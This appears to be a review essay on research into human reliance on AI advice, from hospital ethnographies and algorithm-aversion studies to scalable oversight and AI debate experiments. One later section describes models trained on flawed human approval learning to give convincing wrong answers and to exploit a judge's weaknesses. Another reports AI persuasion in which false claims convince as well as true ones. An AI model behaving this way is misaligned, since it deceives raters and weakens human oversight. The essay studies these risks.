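Fieldworkers in hospitals found that the result often depended on work the designers had not included in the system. In their 2020 study of Duke's Sepsis Watch, Elish and Watkins found that nurses needed considerable skill to phone physicians about the system's warnings. The nurses had to judge when to call and how to present the warning to a busy doctor who was not used to a nurse raising a possible diagnosis. They also looked in the patient's chart for information that would make the warning meaningful. Elish and Watkins call this repair work, because the new system had disrupted usual practice and the nurses had to make it workable again.

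An experiment that showed physicians a risk score on a screen would have left out the nurses' work. It might have underestimated the alarm's effect, because a tactful nurse with the chart open is more persuasive than a number, or overestimated it, if the hospital then introduced the alarm on a ward where nobody had time to do that work. A hospital that copies the software without the nurses' work is not using the system that Duke tested.

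Elish and Watkins could not measure how much the repair work contributed. That would require comparing similar wards with and without it, and few hospitals would ask nurses to stop being tactful for a study.

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a study of radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The departments used AI tools to help diagnose breast and lung cancer and estimate the age of children's bones. In all three, the AI's results often differed from the radiologist's first impression and came without an explanation, which left the radiologist less certain than before.

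The three departments dealt with this differently. In one, radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their final judgements, and had developed ways of questioning a result by working out how it might relate to what they saw and knew. Radiologists in the other two did not question results in this way, and the AI's results had little influence on their conclusions. Formally, though, doctors in all three departments made decisions with the help of AI.

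The lack of reasons alone doesn't easily explain this, since all three departments had the same problem. The habit of questioning results is a plausible explanation, but the departments also differed in their tools, their images and the kind of judgement they had to make. Three departments are too few to separate these causes. Using the AI's results also doesn't necessarily mean using them well, since radiologists who ignore a poor tool may make better diagnoses than those who rely on it.

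### Trials with working clinicians

Randomised trials in ordinary practice can show whether a particular way of using AI improves results. One of the largest is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, which included about 106,000 women. In the usual screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the new procedure, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest.

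Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening with AI found 338 cancers, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 262, or 5.0 per 1,000, without it. AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%. But some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted cancers that women discovered between screenings, many of which screening had missed.

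Gommers and colleagues reported those figures in *The Lancet* in 2026. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The new arrangement may therefore have missed fewer cancers or slightly more, but an increase of over 18% is unlikely. This is good evidence that saving the radiologists' time was safe, but it doesn't show that individual radiologists knew when to trust the AI, because the trial changed several things at once, including how many people read each image.

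*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by the company Penda Health. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, had a language model tool that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

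These reductions are encouraging, with some reservations. OpenAI, which made the model, took part in the study. The reviewers judged written records, and a tool that checks notes may improve the notes more than the care. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups.

The clinics had also worked to get staff to use the tool, by coaching them and changing when the warnings appeared, and Korom and colleagues consider this work important to the result. This seems consistent with Elish and Watkins's findings at Duke, although the nurses there had to invent such work, while in Nairobi the organisation planned much of it.

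### What each kind of study gives up

| Kind of study | Control over causes | Realism | Chance to see rare failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | High | Low | Researchers can stage them, but often stage too many |
| Simulator with professionals | Fairly high | High for people and equipment, but mistakes harm nobody | Researchers can stage them, but have few crews |
| Randomised trial at work | High for the whole arrangement, low for its parts | High | Researchers have to wait for them |
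| Ethnography | Low | Highest | Mostly luck |

The last column causes the most trouble for anyone who wants to study real work. Suppose operators miss 20% of a system's failures with one design and 40% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers need roughly

16 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.2² = 84

failures with each design, where 0.3 is the average of the two rates and 0.2 is the difference between them. If the system fails once in 10,000 uses, they would have to observe 840,000 uses of each design. In a simulator they could stage one failure for each of 168 operators.

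A trial at work can therefore produce a favourable average but almost no evidence about the rare failures that worry safety engineers. Researchers can stage failures instead of waiting for them, but this is only useful if the staged failure resembles a real one and the operator doesn't expect it.

### A study that could settle it

Researchers could run a better test of the lumberjack effect with nuclear plant operators, who already train regularly in simulators. They could add the experiment to training at many plants instead of relying on eight crews. They would first send an ethnographer into the control rooms to find out who checks the procedures, when, and with whose help. Otherwise the simulation might leave out the colleague who normally catches mistakes, which would make automation look more dangerous than it is.

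The researchers would then randomly assign crews to procedures with more or less automation and record their routine performance over several ordinary sessions. In a later session, without warning, the system would report that an open valve was closed. Right afterwards, the researchers could stop the simulation and ask the operators what state the valve was in. Each crew would face only one such failure, so the interruption couldn't affect how they responded to a later one.

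This would answer all the main objections to the earlier experiment. The support system itself would fail, and the researchers would measure both sides of the trade-off and ask crews about the actual state of the plant. Detecting the difference in the example would take about 84 crews for each version, since the unit of analysis is the crew rather than the individual operator. The researchers should also decide beforehand how large a loss would matter. If crews with more automation did better in routine work and missed many more failures, the experiment would show the effect described by Wickens and colleagues in professionals. If the confidence interval excluded a loss large enough to matter, Jamieson and Skraaning would be right about this kind of work, though perhaps not about aircraft.

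Hospitals would need to divide the test in two, because nobody may give doctors false reassurance about real patients. They could first randomly assign wards to different arrangements for the same alarm, such as a telephone call from a nurse or a message on the physician's screen, and compare how soon septic patients got treatment and how many others got it needlessly. Ethnographers would record what staff did to make each arrangement work. The hospitals could then stage the alarm's failures in training sessions with the same staff and simulated patients, including the calls, chart checks and interruptions that the ethnographers had seen.

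## Do people rely on machines too much or too little?

A hospital that stages alarm failures in training needs to know whether to expect nurses to follow the alarm when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right. Two well-known sets of experiments seem to conflict. In the first, people avoided a statistical model that predicted better than they did. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, a preference for a person's judgement over an algorithm's when the algorithm's is at least as good. In the second, people gave the same advice more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it, which psychologists call algorithm appreciation.

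### Giving up on a model that errs

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to act as admissions officers for a business school. In the first of their five studies, 361 people read about real past students, including their test scores and work experience, and predicted how well each had done compared with classmates, as a percentile. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

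The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group watched the model predict the results of 15 students and saw its error each time. Another made 15 predictions of their own and saw their own errors, a third did both, and the last did neither. All participants then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten more students, at a dollar for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the student's actual result.

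People who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to bet on it, but seeing their own errors did not make them significantly less likely to bet on themselves. Those who saw both the model's predictions and the human ones were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them, across the five studies, had seen it do better. The same pattern appeared when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and when the alternative to the model was another participant's predictions.

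People who chose their own predictions over the model's earned less as a result. In the first study, the model's predictions would have earned $1.78 on average, and people's own would have earned $1.38. But the model was still poor, coming within 5 percentiles of the true value only about 18% of the time. People who had not seen it make predictions guessed that it did so 47% of the time, while people who had watched only the model guessed 28%. The second group was right to have less confidence in the model, though their estimate was still too high.

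People who had seen both sets of predictions misjudged how their own compared with the model's. They thought that 37% of the model's predictions and 32% of their own would be close enough, but only about 14% of people's predictions were. Most people who had seen the model's predictions still bet on the human's.

The aversion also looks weaker where the model was good. In the airline task, people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Judging by the reported test statistics, the correlation between having seen both sets of predictions and rejecting the model was about 0.38 in the first study, and 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline studies. The comparison is rough because the studies also differed in their participants and pay, but it is consistent with people reacting partly to how bad the first model was.

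In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its answers even slightly.

### One piece of advice, two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) varied only the label on a piece of advice. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and let them guess again. Some read that this was the average guess of earlier participants, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from those participants' guesses. Both descriptions were true, because taking an average is a simple algorithm.

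To measure how far people moved, the researchers used the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 40, is advised 60 and settles on 50, their weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0, and adopting it completely gives 1.

On average, people gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. The gap was similar when they predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 and 0.21) and when they predicted how much one stranger would like another (0.38 and 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of this last experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

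One explanation is that people take the word "algorithm" as a sign of quality. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which combines 129 datasets, found that people move their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggests low quality, 37% when it is neutral and 48% when it suggests high quality. Participants in the weight-guessing experiment moved nearly as far towards the algorithm's advice as people do in the high-quality case, although they knew almost nothing about the algorithm.

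### More weight, but how much is right?

The weight of advice doesn't show whether people were right to change their estimates. If the true answer in the example is 60, moving from 40 to 50 halves the error. If it is 35, the same move triples the error, from 5 to 15. An average weight can also mislead, since 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway toward the advice or that half the people adopted it and the rest ignored it.

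To say how much weight advice deserves, one has to know how accurate it is. Suppose neither the person nor the adviser tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent. The weight that makes the average squared error smallest is then

best weight = *V*(self) / (*V*(self) + *V*(advice)),

where *V* is each one's average squared error. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the advice is the average of *n* independent people who are each as accurate as the person receiving it, *V*(advice) is *V*(self)/*n*, and the best weight rises to *n*/(*n* + 1). For the average of 314 people that is 0.997, so a sensible person would drop their own guess.

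Logg and colleagues tested this case on 671 people. Some saw one randomly chosen person's guess, and others saw the output of an algorithm based on 314 people's guesses. They gave the single person a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm a higher weight of 0.34, which is algorithm appreciation. Both weights were below the best ones, by about 0.26 for the person and 0.66 for the algorithm, so people under-used the algorithm by much more even though they preferred it.

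### How both findings can be true

The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants never found out how accurate the algorithm was. In Dietvorst's experiments, people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it to the human or were roughly indifferent. Apparently many people start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see mistakes, perhaps partly because they expect too much at the start. In one airline study, people who had seen no predictions thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got about 6 right.

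Whether people rely on a model also depends on the alternative. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone the model's record, 88% of participants chose the model over another participant's prediction, and 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore confidence in one's own judgment.

Experts may be more prone than other people to give advice too little weight. In another of Logg's experiments, 70 professionals in American national security gave advice little weight whether it was labelled as coming from an algorithm or from people. When it was labelled as an algorithm's, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary online participants, who gave it more weight. But the comparison covers only three events, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong, so it is weak evidence that the experts generally gave advice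 too little weight.

Some people also keep their preference whatever they learn. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about equally when they had to choose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about the algorithm, but many others did not.

### What the meta-analyses add

In 2025 several teams tried to explain the conflicting results by combining hundreds of them. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, proposed that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than a person and the task doesn't seem to require treating them as an individual. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of a task that meets both conditions, and therapy as one where people want a human who recognises their circumstances.

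The analysis covered 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 people. When both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). When either did not hold, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations (0.37 to 0.63). If ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

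The theory does better than some alternatives. Qin and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much logic or emotion they involved, but this did not significantly predict when people would prefer AI. Even in the favourable cases, results varied widely. After the researchers removed eight outliers, the average preference for AI was 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.31, which implies that people would truly favour humans in roughly one comparison in five. The included papers run only to 2022, so they provide little evidence about how people respond to current chatbots.

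Unsurprisingly, people prefer whichever adviser they think is more capable. The more informative result is that capability is not enough when people want personal treatment. Neither result shows whether people judge capability correctly. Someone who follows an AI, wrongly believing it is better than a doctor, would still count as showing appreciation.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found an average effect of 0.21 in favour of humans over AI. They argue that this preference is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. The average effect fell from 0.42 in work published from 2015 to 2019 to 0.12 in work since 2020. AI improved over those years, but researchers may also have changed which systems and tasks they asked about.

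*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) also reports a small and decreasing reluctance, based on 287 effect sizes. Reviews of the same literature probably include many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The reviews disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded more negatively to robots than to other kinds of AI, while Qin and colleagues found that people appreciated robots more than algorithms without a body. Only 13 of the 440 effects in Zehnle's data concern robots, so neither result is a good basis for deciding whether a hospital alarm should have a robot body.

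### The answer depends on the question

Qin and colleagues found that people favoured AI more in their attitudes than in their behaviour. If a bank introduced a software adviser, for example, researchers could measure attitudes by asking customers how competent it seems or how comfortable they feel with it, and behaviour by asking whether they will let it invest their savings.

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis with a similar result. When people had to decide whether to follow advice, they generally preferred it from a human. When they evaluated advice as bystanders, the researchers found no significant difference. This doesn't establish that bystanders consider the two equally good, although the summary concludes that they do. The preference for human advice was also weaker when the decision mattered less to people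 personally.

In Zehnle's data, the preference for humans also differed between types of attitude. It was 0.11 for judgements of competence or performance and 0.31 for feelings, compared with 0.22 for behavioural responses. A study that asked about competence would therefore find people friendlier to AI in attitude than in behaviour, while one that asked about comfort would find them less friendly. Most of this evidence comes from situations without consequences, as participants had a real incentive to choose well in only 52 of the 440 comparisons.

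Responses to AI also depend on the design of the experiment. In a between-subjects experiment, each person judges either the human or the AI, while in a within-subjects experiment, the same person judges both and can compare them. A customer who sees only the software may judge it against other software and rate it 5 out of 7, then lower that to 4 when a human adviser appears next to it. Both reviews found more favourable responses to AI in between-subjects experiments. In Zehnle's data, the preference for humans was 0.19 in between-subjects experiments and 0.38 in within-subjects experiments.

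Neither design is right for every situation. A hospital choosing between a new alarm and an extra nurse has to compare the two, but a nurse who already has the alarm usually doesn't.

People also don't always prefer the human when they compare the two. When Logg and colleagues let people choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant with no special skill, 39 of 52 chose the algorithm. In Zehnle's data, about four in five comparisons were between an AI and a human expert. People preferred the human by 0.27 in those comparisons, but had virtually no preference when the human was not an expert (0.01 in the AI's favour). A patient who chooses a doctor over an algorithm may therefore do so more out of respect for doctors than distrust of algorithms.

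### Wrong answers from language models

Recent experiments instead mostly test what people do when a chatbot is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an AI assistant whose answers were sometimes wrong.

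Gizmodo's *Cognitive surrender is a new and useful term* reports that people consulted an AI system about half the time and accepted 93% of its correct answers. Shaw and Nave found that they also accepted 73.2% of its wrong answers. People were thus only somewhat better than chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

In the third experiment, half of the participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this raised the rejection rate for wrong advice from 20% to 42%. Because the same participants got both the bonus offer and the feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects.

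People may also accept an AI's answer when they would otherwise have said they didn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. Access to the advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" as an answer and made people more confident. When nothing depended on accuracy, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right on their own. Paying for accuracy made people ask the AI less and get more right, much as accountability for accuracy had reduced errors in Skitka's flight simulations. But even when paid, they said "I don't know" much less often than people without the AI.

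Participants who accept wrong answers in these experiments may be acting reasonably. To study wrong answers, researchers have to include plenty of them, perhaps many more than people meet in ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot answers 95 of 100 everyday questions correctly, while its user would get 60 right alone and can't tell which of the chatbot's answers are wrong. Without checking, the user does best by accepting every answer and getting 95 right. If a researcher showed this user only wrong answers, the user would accept them all and look gullible.

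This defence is weaker when people know the system's recent record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a language model argued for an answer and participants could change theirs. Some participants learned that the model had argued for a false position four times in a row. It still persuaded those who were unsure of their own answer 61% of the time, but those who were already very confident only 21% of the time, which was not significantly above chance.

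The feedback probably did have an effect. In another of these experiments, the model changed the minds of 89% of unsure participants who had received no feedback. In another, people relied on the model 83% of the time from the first round, so good performance could do little to raise their trust. This fits the explanation that connects Logg's results with Dietvorst's, in which people start with high expectations and lower them after errors. But Dietvorst's participants gave up a model that was still better than they were, while many participants in these experiments kept following one that had just been wrong four times.

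### Both mistakes at once

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports both over-reliance and under-reliance in the same experiment. The AI gave correct advice in 75% of cases. People overrode the AI in 30.5% of all cases, including 20.8% of all cases in which its advice was correct. They rejected about 28% of the correct advice and accepted about 61% of the wrong advice. Even if every rejection of wrong advice had led to the right answer, they would have been right only about 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had accepted all the advice.

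Changing the interface didn't solve this. With one version, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% of the correct advice but rejected only 35.4% of the wrong advice. People followed the AI more often with the second version, but they were not much better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Looking only at the correct advice would make the second version seem like an improvement.

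One person can easily both prefer a human's advice and overlook a machine's error, because these are different decisions. Preferring a human means choosing between two advisers, while automation bias arises when someone already has an answer and must decide whether to spend time checking it. These averages could also conceal a split between people who accept everything and people who reject everything.

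For example, a nurse may say in a survey that she would rather rely on an experienced colleague than on an alarm to detect sepsis. On a night shift with twelve patients and no such colleague, she may still take the alarm's silence as a sign that a patient is well and not look at the chart. Researchers would find algorithm aversion if they surveyed her, but automation bias if they observed her in a simulator.

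### The same behaviour with a different machine

Before applying either label to the nurse, one has to know how good the alarm is. Suppose that she and the alarm sometimes disagree about whether a patient has sepsis, and that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad:

| When they disagree, the alarm is right | She always trusts herself | She always trusts the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | Sensible | Relies on it too much |
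| 50% of the time | Loses nothing | Loses nothing |
| 70% of the time | Relies on it too little | Sensible |

She behaves the same way in every row of a given column, but she would do better than either fixed policy if she could tell when the alarm was right.

Much of the research leaves out the information needed to choose a row. For 275 of the 440 comparisons in Zehnle's data, the coding doesn't show whether the AI was better or worse than the human. Where it does, the preference for humans was 0.53 when the AI was worse, 0.23 when the two were equal, and 0.11 when the AI was better. The preference therefore weakens as the AI's relative quality improves, as it should. Preferring a human to a worse AI is good judgement, so an average that includes those cases overstates how much people undervalue machines.

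The same applies to the decline in resistance since 2020. People may be responding to improvements in the systems, or their trust may be growing faster than the systems' reliability. The trend in preferences can't distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would also have to measure how often the systems were right over the same years, which requires someone who can judge whether they were right.

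## Can people judge the work of systems that know more than they do?

People can easily check a chatbot's answer to a puzzle if they know the solution, but it is much harder for them to check its review of a field of medicine or its mathematical proof when it knows more about the subject than they do. AI researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. It became a question for social science because developers use people's judgements to train AI systems as well as to check them.

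### How a mistaken judgement enters the system

In a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or rank a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict the ratings, then adjust the first model until its answers score highly. The model therefore learns to produce answers that people approve of. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) argues that people working under time pressure make errors of judgement, and that training then builds these errors into the system.

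Raters' random mistakes do limited harm because they tend to cancel out over many ratings, but errors that most raters share don't cancel out. Suppose a model can't find the right answer to a certain kind of question, and raters approve its response 30% of the time if it admits this, 10% if it gives an obviously wrong answer, and 60% if it gives a convincing wrong answer. Training would push the model towards the convincing wrong answer, even though nobody wanted that and the model needs no intention to deceive.

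Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, warn that if raters can't tell true answers from false ones, training models on their ratings will teach the models merely to sound truthful. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI safety research, much of which is hard to check, so approval of a result doesn't show that it is correct.

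Experiments support parts of these arguments. In the flattery experiments, people gave higher ratings to chatbots that took their side. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also cites a study in which researchers trained language models to convince a weaker model acting as judge. Accuracy on mathematical reasoning rose, but the models also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Because the judge was a machine, this is only indirect evidence about people. To test the argument on people, researchers would have them mark a model's answers before and after it was trained on their approval, and compare how many wrong answers they accepted.

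### The case for social scientists

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, drew a practical conclusion from this dependence on human judgement. Both then worked at OpenAI. They argued as follows:

1. Human values are too complicated to write down as rules, so developers have to teach them to a system by asking people a great many questions.
2. People answer some of these questions badly because they are biased, lack knowledge or can't think for long enough.
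3. Researchers have proposed methods for getting better answers, such as having two AI systems argue in front of a person. Whether these methods work depends on how people reason, which only experiments on people can show.
4. The AI systems of 2019 could not argue well enough in ordinary language, but people could play their part.
5. An experiment made up entirely of people requires skill in designing such experiments, which most AI safety researchers lack.

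In one of their informal trials, two players argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest player usually won. But a judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to invent details quickly. An AI system might not find this hard, so the method's success with people would be little evidence that it could catch an AI system lying.

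The fourth step is the most out of date. Irving and Askell proposed human stand-ins only until AI systems could take part, and by 2023 researchers were using GPT-4 as a debater. Researchers can now study how people judge an AI's arguments by showing them arguments an AI has made, so they no longer need humans to stand in for current systems. The experiments still need human judges and careful design.

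A cognitive scientist raised a different objection in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*. They argued that readers took the title of Irving and Askell's 2019 paper too broadly. In their view, the work it describes would suit a few quantitative researchers who can program and run large experiments, and they estimated that there were at most two openings a year for such people. Critics replied that the number of jobs doesn't show how much work needs doing. The critics have a point, but the post is right about the paper's scope. Irving and Askell's list of useful fields includes psychology, economics, political science and law but not anthropology, and their proposed experiments are about the judge's reasoning rather than the judge's workplace.

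### Two debaters and a judge

The method that Irving and Askell discuss in most detail is debate, in which two AI systems defend different answers to a question and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train the systems to win.

Suppose someone asks two AI systems where to go on holiday, and one recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person may not have thought of either point but can follow both. Debate between systems could help people reach answers they would not have found alone, if refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully.

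Debate could also make a poor judge worse. Someone who welcomes any argument that confirms a prejudice would reward the system that supplied the most of them. Irving and Askell suggest that debate may correct the biases of judges above some threshold of ability and amplify the biases of those below it, though they call this only an intuition. The judge also needs some way to check the debaters' claims. If two debaters have seen the result of a coin toss and the judge has not, their arguments cannot help the judge determine how the coin landed.

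### Early results with human judges

Michael and colleagues tested debate on questions about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, were mostly members of New York University's debate team or the research team. Two debaters could read the story, and one defended the correct answer while the other defended a tempting wrong one. They could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, whom the researchers assigned to defend the right answer half the time.

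Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and in 74% of 96 sessions with a single adviser. With samples this size, debate's true advantage could be anywhere from about zero to 20 percentage points. Advisers who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate's advantage disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% with a single adviser. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. As a single adviser, it left judges right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one. The researchers had added the single-adviser condition partway through the project. These early results are more useful for showing how to run such an experiment than for predicting how debate will work with better systems.

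The judges' confidence was less impressive than their accuracy. Their score was

log₂(probability they gave the right answer) − 0.05 × number of times they prolonged the session.

A judge who answers 50% and stops immediately scores −1, while one who gives the right answer only a 10% chance scores at most −3.3. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions, where they would have scored better by answering 50% at the start. The penalty for long sessions explains part of this shortfall, and misplaced confidence explains much of the rest.

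In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in a similar setting, again with a text hidden from the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped human judges substantially, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. That is encouraging, because more persuasive debaters could instead have deceived people more often.

### Judges who start with an opinion

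*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied people who, unlike readers of an unfamiliar story, already had opinions they might defend. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after GPT-4o debated the claim or argued one side of it. GPT-4o could cite reference sources.

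Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Among people with mainstream beliefs, accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with a single adviser. Among sceptics, the advantage was under 5 points and could easily have been due to chance. The 896 sessions came from only 68 people, so they provide less information than 896 separate judges would.

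Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people, each of whom took part in only one session. Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, while a single adviser left it at about 49%.

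Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps human judges. The improvement is statistically significant, but the final accuracy isn't clearly better than guessing. The percentages suggest that the debate group had about 92 judges, which puts the 95% confidence interval for its final accuracy at roughly 47% to 68%. The debate group also began 10 points below the single-adviser group, so it had more room to improve. It finished about 9 points ahead, with an interval from −6 to 24.

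| Study | Debaters | What judges could go on | Right after debate | Right after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Arguments and certified quotations | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Arguments and certified quotations | 78% | 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Arguments with cited sources | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Arguments | 58% | 49% |

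After debate, judges were most accurate in the studies that showed them certified evidence, as the coin-toss example would suggest. But the studies differ in too many other ways for this to be more than weak evidence. The single adviser used for comparison was also deliberately set up to be wrong half the time. Real assistants are usually wrong less often, so the comparison shows only what an opponent adds when the adviser can't be trusted.

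Several judges may do better than one. If three independent judges are each right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A 60% chance of being right becomes 65%, but a 40% chance becomes 35%, so voting helps only if most individual judgements are right. When Carro and colleagues combined their participants' answers into group votes, accuracy after debate was 62.5%, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy. Real juries would gain less than the formula predicts if their members shared a misconception.

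### Being convinced and being right

A persuader succeeds by moving people towards an assigned position, which does not always help a judge reach the right answer. In 223 sessions of Rahman's experiment, a single adviser argued against the judge's first answer. Judges started out wrong in 83 of these sessions, and the adviser persuaded them to switch to the right answer in 62. They started out right in the other 140, and the adviser talked them out of the right answer in 71. The adviser thus changed the judge's answer in 60% of these sessions, but the judges' accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

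Advisers persuaded judges about 75% of the time when the advisers were right and 51% of the time when they were wrong. The judges' accuracy still fell because more of them had started with a correct answer than with a wrong one.

AI systems have meanwhile become very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that first appeared in June 2026, reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In one, elite competitive debaters and AI systems tried to persuade strangers by text to accept positions on British policy. The debaters included four world champions, had prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the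 Children. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and an AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

This further weakens the case for using people to stand in for AI systems. In 2023, student debaters were a better guide than GPT-4 to what a skilled deceiver might do. By 2026, even champion debaters were less persuasive than the systems they would be imitating, at least in writing.

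The AI systems' advantage seems to come from quantity. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims changed people's minds more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People's sense that they had been lied to had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

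Political questions have no agreed correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether people were right to change their minds. The findings about individual claims are more worrying for anyone who trains a system on human approval. People's sense that they had learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones, and raters who feel they have learned a lot will probably give good ratings. These findings are correlations, because the researchers didn't randomly assign false claims.

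The effects on attitudes mostly faded, from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This is reassuring for politics but much less so for AI training, because a rater's verdict enters the data before the effect has faded.

Debate is meant to counter this by giving the other side an equally capable advocate. None of Hackenburg's participants heard from an opponent, so the results don't show that debate would fail. But they suggest limiting how much each side may write, as Carro and colleagues did with a cap of 100 words per turn. It would take another experiment to find out whether a cap makes people better at spotting false claims or only harder to persuade of anything.

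### Experts, long tasks and the judge's employer

In these studies, judges mostly lacked expertise in the subject, but a company could hire people who have it. A physician might notice a false claim about a drug without help from a second system. But experts can also give good advice too little weight, as national security professionals did in Logg's experiment. Irving and Askell point out that knowing a subject may differ from being good at judging arguments, and hope that researchers can find or train "superjudges". Michael's two best judges made no mistakes in a combined 36 human debates, which hints that such people exist. Two average judges chosen in advance would have had about a 0.2% chance of doing this, but these two were picked out afterwards as the best pair, which makes luck more plausible.

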